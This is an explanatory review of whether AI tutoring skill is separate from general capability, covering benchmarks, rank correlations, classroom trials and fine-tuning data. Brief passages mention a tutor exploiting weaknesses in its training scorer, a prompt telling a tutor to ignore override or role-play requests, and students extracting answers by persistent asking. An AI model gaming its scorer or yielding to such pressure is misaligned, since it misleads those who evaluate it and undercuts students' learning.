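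Those beliefs are probably a better guide than a student's first impression. The educators who played learners rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but the experts who reviewed the same conversations preferred Gemini. One educator remarked that ChatGPT-4o would please a lazy student but was a poor tutor. The reviewers were plausibly right, but the study can't confirm it because the people playing students already knew the material and nobody tested what they had learned. The Google team that ran the contest had also worked on the teaching of Gemini, the winning model. Blind comparisons prevent open favouritism, but they can't correct for the bias that arises when a model's developers and judges share the same idea of good teaching.

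### An audit of 88 studies

Most research on AI tutors relies on judgements of this sort. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 (87.5%) did more than check answers when evaluating teaching. Only 34 (38.6%) reported a downstream outcome, meaning a consequence for the learner or the task. Nine (10.2%) combined a learner model, actions based on that model, an explicit tutoring policy and a downstream outcome.

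Even these nine studies provide limited evidence about human learning, because a simulated student's success can count as an outcome. According to the survey's coding, only one of the nine measured what human students learned. That study adapted the difficulty of high-school students' practice over five months and ended with an exam they took without help.

The percentages are not failure rates, because work on a better scorer or a more realistic simulated student doesn't necessarily require a classroom trial. Adak and colleagues also coded unclear cases as absent, which lowers the counts, and they don't claim that their 88 studies represent all research on the subject. Still, readers who see a claim that one model "teaches better" than another should first check whether real students were involved.

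### Which measures can test separability

To find out whether teaching is separable across models, researchers need a teaching score that does not already contain general capability. The overall *ELBench* score fails this test, because a quarter of it is a general capability exam. Suppose that accuracy makes up a share $w$ of a score, that accuracy and the rest of the score are unrelated, and that both vary equally across models. The correlation between accuracy and the total is then

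$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

When accuracy provides one quarter of the points, the correlation is 0.32. For the hint rubric above, where accuracy provides 5 of the 13 points, it is 0.53. In both cases, accuracy and teaching are actually unrelated.

Easy material greatly reduces the problem, because models differ little in accuracy when they all get nearly all the mathematics right. When accuracy varies only a fifth as much as the rest of the score, the built-in correlation for the hint rubric falls to 0.12.

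A score can also be biased the other way if it penalises every full solution. A model that tends to show its working will then score badly even when the student needed to see the solution. Strong solvers may well have this tendency, which would make teaching look more separable from general capability than it is.

Researchers shouldn't try to remove every link with subject knowledge, though. If stronger models ask better questions because they understand the student's mistake, that is real evidence for the by-product hypothesis. The aim is to stop giving teaching marks for solving the problem, and the measures differ in how far they allow this:

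| Measure | How subject accuracy enters | Can it test separability across models? |
|---|---|---|
| Exams on teaching | Indirectly, since they test written knowledge much as general benchmarks do | Only for knowledge about teaching |
| *MathTutorBench*, trained scorer | Very little | Yes, for the style of single replies |
| *TutorBench* | Directly, through criteria on facts and images | Yes, if researchers leave those criteria out |
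| LongTutor | Mostly through diagnosis, which has its own score | Yes, with the teaching score |
| *EducationQ* | Strongly, since the tutor must help with very hard questions | Poorly |
| *TeachBench* | Through the knowledge needed to explain exam topics | Partly, and better on easier topics |
| Google's arena | Through the experts' overall verdict | Partly, with its separate ratings for principles of teaching |

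*TutorBench* is more useful here than its headline score suggests, because Srinivasa and colleagues labelled each criterion by the quality it measures. A researcher can exclude the criteria for factual accuracy and image reading, then compare scores on the rest with a general capability index.

Whether training can improve teaching separately from general capability is easier to test, because researchers can give the same model the same tests before and after training. It is then less of a problem if the teaching score partly depends on accuracy, since researchers can measure problem-solving separately and see whether it changed. The main risk is testing a tutor with the same scorer or simulated student used to train it. If the tutor has learned to exploit a weakness in that scorer, its score will rise even if its teaching hasn't improved, so the test needs a different judge and preferably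 human students.

None of these measures can test separability in use, because none gives a model a long task to complete on its own.

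## Whether stronger models score higher as tutors

If good tutoring follows automatically from general capability, more capable models should also rank higher as tutors. Anyone can check this with published scores, but the answer depends heavily on which tutoring test they use.

### How the test works

The same question has come up in AI safety research. Researchers had proposed many benchmarks for measuring safety, and it was unclear whether a higher score meant a safer model or just a more capable one. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of chat models and found that many of them correlated strongly with it. For tutoring, the comparison would go like this:

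1. Collect the scores of many models on many general benchmarks, none of which tests tutoring.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and it serves as the measure of general capability.
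4. Rank the models by general capability and by tutoring score, and see how well the two rankings agree.

If $z_{mb}$ is the standardised score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the general capability of the model is

$$C_m = \sum_b w_b\, z_{mb}, \qquad \sum_b w_b^2 = 1$$

where the weights $w_b$ are the ones that spread the models out most. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_m$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $m$, and there are $n$ models and no ties, it is

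$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

A high correlation suggests that the tutoring test mostly measures general capability. *Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good, and a test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. So a low correlation is evidence that teaching is separable only if there is another reason to believe the test measures teaching.

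### A worked example with five models

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEdu*, compared their own educational models with five frontier models on three tutoring benchmarks. They also report scores on GAOKAO-Bench, a set of questions from China's university entrance exam, which can stand in roughly for general capability. Ranks are in brackets:

| Model | GAOKAO-Bench | TutorBench | MathTutorBench scaffolding | LongTutor teaching (out of 5) |
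|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% (1) | 54.0% (2) | 87.9% (1) | 2.72 (1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% (2) | 51.0% (3) | 10.5% (4) | 1.89 (4) |
| Kimi K3 | 94.9% (3) | 63.7% (1) | 20.0% (3) | 2.17 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% (4) | 46.3% (4) | 6.3% (5) | 1.62 (5) |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.8% (5) | 38.6% (5) | 77.9% (2) | 2.66 (2) |

On *TutorBench*, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are each one place away from their exam rank, and Kimi K3 is two places away. The squared differences sum to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. On the scaffolding test, GLM-5.3 is three places away from its exam rank, GPT-5.6 Sol two and GPT-5.4 one, which gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The models rank in the same order on LongTutor as on the scaffolding test, so the correlation there is also 0.3.

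Five models are enough to illustrate the method but too few to show whether stronger models score higher as tutors. If the tutoring ranks were random, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur 12% of the time, and 0.3 or more 34% of the time.

The correlations also depend heavily on one model, GLM-5.3. It can't read images, so it received only the text of the *TutorBench* conversations that include a picture. On the conversations without pictures, it comes first with 65.4%, and the correlation with exam scores falls to −0.3. Its exam score also looks wrong. It is listed as 89.8% overall, but an average can't be lower than both of its parts, and GLM-5.3 has 93.4% on the objective questions and 96.3% on the written ones. With the same weights as for Kimi K3, its overall score would be about 95% and it would rank third. The correlation would then fall to 0.2 for *TutorBench* and rise to 0.7 for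 the other two tests, which would reverse the original finding.

Scaffolding scores range from 6% for GPT-5.4 to 88% for Opus 5, and subject knowledge can't account for the gap. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 99% on the mathematics part of the exam, yet the scorer preferred Opus 5's replies to a human teacher's 88% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's only 11% of the time.

### Larger comparisons

The tables in *OmniEdu* also cover eight smaller open models that were not the product of its training: three from the Qwen family and five that other developers had specialised for education. Adding them gives 13 models and the following correlations with exam scores:

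| Tutoring score | Five frontier models | The same, with GLM-5.3 at 95% | All 13 models | The same, with GLM-5.3 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TutorBench | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LongTutor teaching | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| MathTutorBench scaffolding | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

With more models included, GLM-5.3 affects the results less. *TutorBench* and LongTutor scores follow exam scores fairly closely, while scaffolding scores hardly follow them at all. Some of the agreement comes from including much weaker models, which tend to come last on everything. The five education models also can't read images, which lowers their *TutorBench* scores. On the conversations without images, the correlation with exam scores is between 0.6 and 0.7.

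Models vary even more in their written knowledge about teaching. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested 97 models on questions from teachers' exams, and scores ranged from 28% to 89%. The by-product hypothesis would predict a range that wide for a sample of strong and weak models, but the range doesn't show how closely such knowledge follows general capability among the best ones.

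Scores on *TutorBench* have also risen quickly. None of the 16 models that Srinivasa and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above 56%. By April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 68.55%. This rise fits the by-product hypothesis, but it could also be because developers had started to train their models for tutoring. The leaderboard's average scores also show that the benchmark tests much more than restraint. Models averaged 47.3% at adapting explanations to the student, 53.4% at supporting active learning, and only 37.4% when they had to offer alternative solutions, examples or analogies.

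Human ratings of older models point in the same direction. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies by expert tutors, novices and seven language models to student mistakes in 296 mathematics dialogues. Annotators had judged whether each reply recognised the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Larger models generally scored higher, and the best models came close to the experts. But the models pressed students less than the experts did to explain their reasoning, and none of the four criteria penalises giving away the answer.

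Larger models can score lower when the judgement depends more on restraint. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) had three models choose the next teaching step in 75 scenarios from a real tutoring system. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was rated higher for pedagogical soundness than the 70-billion-parameter version and GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed instructions most reliably, but its feedback was often too direct where a good tutor would have asked an open question. The 8-billion-parameter model struggled to follow instructions, so it would still have been hard to deploy as a tutor.

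*CSTutorBench* includes both kinds of criteria. It scored 11 models on helping middle-school students program a virtual robot, and the rank correlation between a model's size and its score was about 0.46. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 79%, ahead of an Nvidia model with 120 billion at 73%, although the top score (89%) went to a 31-billion model from Google's Gemma family. But size is a poor measure of general capability, because newer small models often outperform older large ones. Gemma's 4-billion model rose from 50% to 72% in one generation, passing the older 27-billion version at 69%. All of these figures come from one reply per model to each of 17 questions.

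*Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (Barlog, Craig and Peng, 2026) reports the same contrast between overall scores and scaffolding. On 30 scenarios from an introductory programming course, four models had similar overall scores, from 0.557 to 0.638 out of 1, but their scaffolding scores ranged from 0.087 for Gemini to 0.492 for ChatGPT. This is weak support, because a program produced the scores by searching for keywords and patterns. It counted worked code examples as scaffolding, even though they can easily give away the answer.

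### Whether solving and teaching trade off

The strongest form of the distinct-objective hypothesis predicts that better problem-solvers make worse tutors. *MathTutorBench* reported in 2025 that subject expertise and teaching "appear to form a trade-off" that depends on how far a model has been specialised for tutoring.

Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained for mathematical reasoning, solved 88% of the problems, but its replies beat the human teacher's only 6% of the time. SocraticLM, a tutor that other researchers built from that model, won 39% of the time but solved only 73% of the problems. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, Google's model for education, however, had the best problem-solving score (94%) and tied for the best scaffolding score (64%). Across all eight models, the rank correlation between solving and scaffolding is about 0.2, which is weak but not negative. In these results, then, one model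 became better at tutoring and worse at solving problems when researchers specialised it, but strong solvers were not generally bad tutors.

The 2026 scores don't support a general trade-off either. Opus 5 came first among the five frontier models on both the exam and scaffolding, and every correlation between exam and scaffolding scores in the table above is positive, though some only barely. GPT-5.6 Sol fits a trade-off, with 96% on the exam and 11% on scaffolding, but GPT-5.4 did worse than Opus 5 on both.

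*CSTutorBench* allows a more direct check because it scores factual accuracy and restraint separately. Across its 11 models, those that were more accurate about the robot and its programming blocks also tended to be better at giving a hint instead of the solution (rank correlation of about 0.65). Only eight questions tested restraint, and every model had instructions not to give answers away, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would behave by default.

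### Why some strong models score badly

One possible explanation is a capability threshold. Capability would matter a great deal until a model can reliably solve the problem and find the student's mistake, and after that other factors would determine how well it teaches.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) similarly concluded in *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* that solving ability is necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring. They asked ten models to write short tutorials on about 2,000 school science questions with images, and GPT-4o, playing a student, rated each tutorial from 1 to 5. Models that solved more questions often taught better, but CogVLM2 solved 97% and scored only 2.30 as a tutor, while GPT-4o solved 87% and scored 4.88.

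The "not sufficient" half is better supported, though GPT-4o's own score is suspect because it was also the judge. High solving scores may also overstate a model's capability. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models had memorised the questions, in which case CogVLM2 may be less capable than its 97% implies. Qwen2-VL provides some evidence that solving scores overstate capability. Its 2-billion-parameter version also solved most of the questions but scored 1.68 as a tutor, while its 7-billion-parameter version scored 4.13. Something about the larger model helped it teach, even though the smaller one could already find most of the answers. This fits the by-product hypothesis better than the headline conclusion suggests.

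The scores in *OmniEdu* also fit a threshold. On the *TutorBench* conversations without pictures, the correlation with exam scores is 0.83 among the eight smaller models, but −0.3 among the five frontier models, or 0.2 with GLM-5.3 at 95%. However, the smaller models' exam scores range from 71% to 93%, while the frontier models' scores are all within a few points of each other near the top. Correlations usually shrink when scores vary this little, so a harder exam might reveal a relationship among the frontier models.

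If there is a threshold, models probably reach it sooner for some parts of teaching than for others. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a small judge model to score four commercial tutors. The judge found that they recognised the student's mistake in 92% to 100% of replies, but told the student what to do next in only 47% to 64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first overall with 82.9%, ahead of the newer ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6. That ranking deserves little weight, because the judge often disagreed with human annotators about next steps. But it is plausible that current models almost always spot simple errors and still differ in how they respond to them.

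The default style that each developer trains into its models may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11% on scaffolding and Opus 5 scores 88%. A threshold can't explain that gap, though it can explain why more capability stops helping. The two OpenAI models are at the bottom of both the scaffolding and the LongTutor rankings. In *CSTutorBench*, three of the four models that scored 75% or more for giving hints instead of solutions were Gemma models. Srinivasa and colleagues found that Claude models were ahead of others at supporting active learning but behind on the other two kinds of task in *TutorBench*. Opus 5 still partly fits that pattern, since on the conversations without pictures it was second of the five frontier models at giving hints and last at explaining.

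Results with different instructions also favour this explanation. When the instructions listed what a good tutor does, Liang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate against the human teacher rose from 11% to 60% and Kimi K3's from 20% to 69%, while Opus 5's fell from 88% to 79%. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 82 percentage points to 50. Much of the original gap therefore reflected how the models teach without such instructions, rather than how well they can teach.

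But GPT-5.4 reached only 33% even with those instructions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss did worse in *CSTutorBench*, scoring 6% for giving hints instead of solutions even though it was told not to give away answers. It did reasonably well on accuracy and on giving the student a next step. Either these models' tendency to answer is too strong for instructions to overcome, or they lack some skill that the others have.

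The last possibility is that teaching is a real second factor, a distinct ability that some models have more of than their general capability would predict. If so, different tutoring tests should agree with each other even after allowing for general capability. The partial correlation measures this. If $x$ and $y$ are two tutoring scores and $c$ is general capability, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\, r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xc}^2)(1 - r_{yc}^2)}}$$

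Across the 13 models, scaffolding and LongTutor teaching scores have a rank correlation of 0.42. Controlling for exam scores raises this to about 0.58, or 0.46 if GLM-5.3's exam score is set at 95%. For the five frontier models, the order is the same on both tests, although one scores single replies and the other relies on long student histories. The two tests therefore seem to measure something in common that the exam doesn't.

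This common element could still be style. A model that tends to ask questions before explaining would score higher with both scorers, whether or not its questions were well chosen. With so few models, the partial correlation could also be a coincidence. Default style probably accounts for more of the differences among frontier models than a separate teaching skill does. The main evidence is that a paragraph of instructions removed so much of the gap. The case for a separate skill would be stronger if models of equal general capability, all given good instructions, still differed widely in how much their students learned.

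## Changing the instructions and software around a fixed model

If a model teaches badly under one set of instructions and well under another, it was already able to teach and only its default behaviour was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an example, because its scaffolding score rose sharply once its instructions listed what good tutors do.

If a model teaches well under some set of instructions, that shows it can teach, provided the instructions didn't supply the teaching knowledge. If a teacher writes into them that pupils often forget to reduce the tens column, and the model then spots that mistake, the teacher deserves part of the credit for the diagnosis. Bad teaching is much weaker evidence that a model can't teach, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right instructions yet.

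### An experiment with GPT-4 in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on nearly a thousand high-school students in autumn 2023, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They used GPT-4, which is far behind today's models, but they measured what students could do once they no longer had the AI.

In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in the practice period. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with one of two chatbots, both running on GPT-4.

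The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions for both chatbots. GPT Base, the plain chatbot, had instructions to act as a tutor but also to follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor had to ask students for their work before helping, begin with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. For each problem, its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes with advice on how to respond, all written by teachers.

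The scores below are the control group's averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot:

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam, which they took on their own. The 95% confidence interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from about 3 percentage points below the control group to 2 points above it, so GPT Tutor may have had a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

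GPT Tutor's instructions therefore removed the harm that GPT Base caused, but they did not make GPT-4 more useful for learning than a textbook. This is good evidence that the default behaviour was wrong, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 was already a good teacher.

The harm seems to have come from students copying answers. They most often asked GPT Base for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly made the same request. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had absorbed the faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on those problems too. Students also misjudged how the tools affected their learning. Those with GPT Base did not think it had reduced their learning, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam performance.

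The experiment's main weakness as evidence about separability is that GPT Tutor had both rules about giving hints and the teachers' solutions and notes, while GPT Base had neither. GPT-4 got about half the problems wrong by itself, so the solutions probably explain a good part of GPT Tutor's lead on the practice problems. No class had the rules without the solutions and notes, so the experiment can't show how well GPT-4 would have taught with general instructions alone.

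A current model would need the solutions much less. In the trial by Northcutt and colleagues, newer models produced learning gains with only two light prompts, although they were compared with unrelated videos, which are easier to beat than textbooks and practice problems.

### Study modes

AI companies have since built teaching instructions into their products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), ChatGPT's study mode runs on instructions the company wrote with teachers and specialists in learning. They call for questions and hints instead of immediate answers, explanations in manageable pieces at the student's level, and quizzes to check understanding. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* describes a similar learning mode in Claude, which asks follow-up questions and encourages reflection. Google's Gemini app has a comparable mode called Guided Learning,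 but Google has also trained Gemini for teaching, so the app's behaviour in that mode may not come from instructions alone.

OpenAI built study mode with custom instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the mode would be inconsistent and make some mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) still described study mode as running on custom instructions.

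The same announcement gives early results from a randomised trial with over 300 college students preparing for two exams. A control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of study mode in nominally 40-minute sessions. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

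These results are encouraging for AI tutoring, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the instructions. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics could have come from study mode's questions and hints or from having a capable chatbot to ask. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same model to two groups and turn study mode on for only one.

Students can also turn study mode off mid-conversation. When study mode launched, BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* pointed out that students had to choose it themselves and that parents could not lock it on. Students who only want the answer are the most likely to leave it, and in the Turkish experiment, students with the plain chatbot asked for the answer more than they did anything else.

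OpenAI has since made some of this the default for younger users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), ChatGPT automatically gives a version with stronger protections to anyone it estimates to be under 18 or who gives an age from 13 to 17. ABP Live's *5 ChatGPT Features Parents Should Know About* reports that this version can nudge students who seem to want an assignment done for them. Parents can also set study hours during which new chats start in study mode, although this does not by itself keep students in that mode.

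Default settings matter because so many students rely on them, and instructions that could make a model teach well don't help a student who never turns them on. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year. It also acknowledges that using a general-purpose chatbot "is not itself a learning intervention". OpenAI has not established how many of these conversations are productive practice and how many are requests for quick answers.

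### Software that chooses the next problem

Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, sees a basic weakness in chatbots that wait for students to ask questions. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," she told The Hechinger Report in *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. Her team kept the chatbot the same and changed which problems students practised on.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in ten Taipei high schools, where students took a five-month course in Python programming. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate algorithm chose the difficulty of each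 problem from four levels.

The algorithm keeps many guesses about a student, each combining a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling on performance. After every problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the result well. Suppose there are only two guesses, "fast learner" and "slow learner", with equal weight. A fast learner would solve a certain hard problem in one serious attempt 60% of the time, and a slow learner 20% of the time. If the student solves it in one attempt, the weight on "fast learner" rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should leave the student performing best, and assigns the first problem in that sequence. It repeats the calculation after seeing the result.

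A language model supplies some of the evidence by estimating how many of a student's attempts were serious and rating the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot. Older tutoring software often recorded only whether an answer was right. Students here rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a typing or syntax error, so that method would have wrongly shown that they never learned anything.

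At the end of the trial, students took a written exam in person, without devices. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling by dividing 0.15 by the 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations that students in strong school systems gain in a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

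Since the chatbot and its instructions were the same for everyone, the gain came from changing the software around the language model. A funder could therefore improve learning without paying for a better model. The adaptive sequence also changed how students used the chatbot. A language model rated the adaptive group's conversations as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers. Someone comparing the two groups' transcripts might have mistakenly concluded that the adaptive group had a better tutor.

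It is less clear that the gain came from how the algorithm set problem difficulty. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent around three minutes longer on each and, according to The Hechinger Report, practised for about twice as long per module. Chung and colleagues find that the extra time on the platform could account for essentially all of the improvement, but they did not assign time at random, so they can't be sure it was the cause.

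The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, partly because harder problems did not significantly raise exam scores in an earlier pilot. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and its estimate was positive and very imprecise. A fixed sequence of harder problems might have produced some of the gain.

The benefit was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. All the students had volunteered for a course that could help their college applications, so students who are behind and less motivated may respond differently. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

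Tutoring programs were choosing problems to suit the student long before language models. The Hechinger Report notes that well-designed ones raised learning considerably, but many students did not want to use them. Language models may help by making such programs more pleasant to use and by reading students' work more closely. The trial can't show how much that closer reading added, because no group had an adaptive sequence based only on right and wrong answers.

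A defender of the by-product hypothesis could also argue that a stronger general model would choose good problems by itself. It would be worth comparing such a model with the separate algorithm, because predicting which problem will help most depends on data about how students learn. Chung and colleagues had to calibrate their algorithm with data from the pilot.

More elaborate software doesn't always lead to more learning. Adak and colleagues describe a system in which two AI agents taught from a script that teachers could edit. Students found it more engaging than reading, but they didn't learn significantly more from it in the short term.

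### Where instructions fall short

A language model writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, which begins with the model's instructions. As the conversation grows, the instructions become a smaller share of the text, which may be one reason their influence fades. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan in which tutors instructed to stay at a certain proficiency level drifted from it over long conversations.

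Students can also persuade a tutor to give more help than its instructions intend. To prevent this, Bastani and colleagues told GPT Tutor to ignore requests to play a role or override its instructions. But students may succeed just by continuing to ask. In one conversation from the Taipei trial, a student who had to write a program that identifies odd numbers said they had no idea how to start. The chatbot suggested using the remainder. The student asked whether to use "if", and it said yes. It then refused to give the answer, as its rules required, but by that point the student had most of the method without having tried anything. It is hard to write a rule that would prevent this without also denying hints to a student who really is lost.

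A model may not use the information it is given about a student. Borchers and Shou also tested this, using three models from 2024 and scenarios in which parents were helping their children solve equations in a tutoring program. The models had to suggest what the parent should say next, based on the student's correct steps, mistakes and hints so far, the skills involved, and the program's suggested next step. Borchers and Shou removed one of these five kinds of information at a time and measured whether the suggestions changed in meaning. The change was significant for only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information, when Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters wasn't given the student's mistakes.

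Fifteen independent tests would produce at least one false positive at that threshold 54% of the time, so even the one response to mistakes could be due to chance. But the test could also have missed sensible adjustments to a model's advice, because Borchers and Shou counted a change only if it was larger than the typical difference between suggestions paired at random, including suggestions for different scenarios. The method is worth repeating on current models with a more sensitive comparison.

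A teacher's judgement may be the hardest part to put into instructions. Google's LearnLM team has argued that teachers' intuitions about good teaching are hard to express in a prompt. GPT Tutor, for example, was told to give more information if the student still struggled, but not how to distinguish a student who is struggling usefully from one who is stuck. The teachers could fill some of that gap by listing likely mistakes for each problem because the experiment had only 57 practice problems, but a tutor that has to help with anything a student brings can't depend on such notes. Experienced teachers can often show what they would do with a particular student even when they can't state the rule behind it, and a developer can train a model on those examples.

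## Training on examples of good teaching

Supervised fine-tuning lets a developer train a model on conversations with good tutors without first writing down rules for good tutoring. It also directly tests whether training can change teaching ability without changing general capability. In published results, one model's score in school mathematics fell by half, while other models improved on almost everything. Much of the difference seems to come from how the developers prepared and mixed the examples.

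### What a model learns from an example

Suppose the pupil who wrote 52 − 38 = 26 is talking to a good tutor, who replies by asking what 26 + 38 comes to. The developer gives the model the conversation up to that point. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters to make the tutor's actual reply more likely. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the tutor's reply, training reduces the loss

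$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model that usually starts with the solution might give the tutor's opening word a probability of 5%, which adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 60%, the word adds only 0.5.

The formula leaves out what happened to the pupil afterwards, so a model scores as well for copying a question that confused the pupil as for copying one that helped. Adak and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches the form of tutoring but not how to weigh competing educational goals. The developer therefore has to make those judgements when choosing the examples.

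### Where the conversations come from

Google found text chats between human tutors and learners less useful than it expected for training LearnLM-Tutor, its first fine-tuned tutor. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google paid educators and learners to hold these conversations. They varied in quality, went off topic and did not demonstrate any particular teaching skill, and Google left them out of the training data for later versions.

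The final version relied mainly on three other sources. The first was conversations between two language models playing tutor and learner. When the learner model had to make a mistake, the software passed the details to the tutor model so that it could respond to the right error. The second was dialogues that the team created from school word problems with worked solutions. The third was a small number of exemplary conversations that teachers wrote with some help from AI, and the team gave these extra weight. Jurenka and colleagues found that the human-written examples mostly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the synthetic ones filled gaps in more substantive skills, such as finding and correcting mistakes.

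A developer can also use a model to generate nearly all of the training examples. *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 play a student, a teacher and a "dean" who checked the teacher's replies. In one problem, Julie read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and the student thinks she read 12 today. The teacher's draft asked the student to work out 12 times 2. The dean rejected it because it gave away the calculation instead of addressing the mistake, and changed the question to how many pages Julie read today. The process produced 35,000 conversations with six types of student.

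The balance of examples matters as much as their quality. Liu and colleagues added short exchanges to their tutor's training data in which students gave right answers, gave wrong answers, asked questions or went off topic. With all four kinds, the tutor recognised 98% of right answers. When they removed only the right-answer exchanges, the figure fell to 58%, lower than the 89% with no short exchanges at all. The tutor had still trained on many wrong answers, which probably biased it towards judging answers wrong.

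Human judges preferred the finished tutor to GPT-4 overall, although the tutor had only 6 billion parameters and had learned from GPT-4's conversations. GPT-4 could evidently teach better under supervision than it did by default, and a much smaller model learned that behaviour through training. This complicates the question of separability, because a more capable general model can also write better training examples.

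### Filtering the examples and attaching instructions

Most collected examples are unsuitable, and developers now use other models to sort them. To build the OmniEdu training set, Liang and colleagues started with more than 100 datasets and educational resources and kept about 4.5% of the educational examples:

| Step | Educational examples left |
|---|---|
| Collect the sources | about 1,340,000 |
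| Remove duplicates, faulty records, irrelevant material and overlaps with the final tests | 870,711 |
| Have a Qwen model score each example from 0 to 100, keep the good ones and repair or reject the rest | 440,100 |
| Thin out the largest sources, then have GPT-5.6 Terra grade each relevant quality from 1 to 5 | 121,318 |
| Choose a varied selection within a length budget for each kind of task | 60,951 |

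For tutoring replies, the Qwen model also checked whether the tutor revealed the answer too early. The last step repeatedly picked the example least similar to those already chosen, so that thousands of near-identical exercises didn't crowd out rarer situations.

The remaining examples still contradict each other, because an exam solution should state the answer and a hint should withhold it. A model trained on both needs some indication of which one the user wants. Liang and colleagues attached one of 20 instructions to each example to match its task, such as solving a problem and giving reasons, diagnosing an error or teaching by Socratic questioning.

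SocraticLM shows how much these labels can matter. Its developers trained it on both tutoring and problem-solving, with different instructions for each. Human judges gave its teaching 0.62 on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0.5. Without the separate instructions it scored 0.02, probably because it no longer had a signal for when to guide a student and when to solve the problem.

### How tutoring data can damage other abilities

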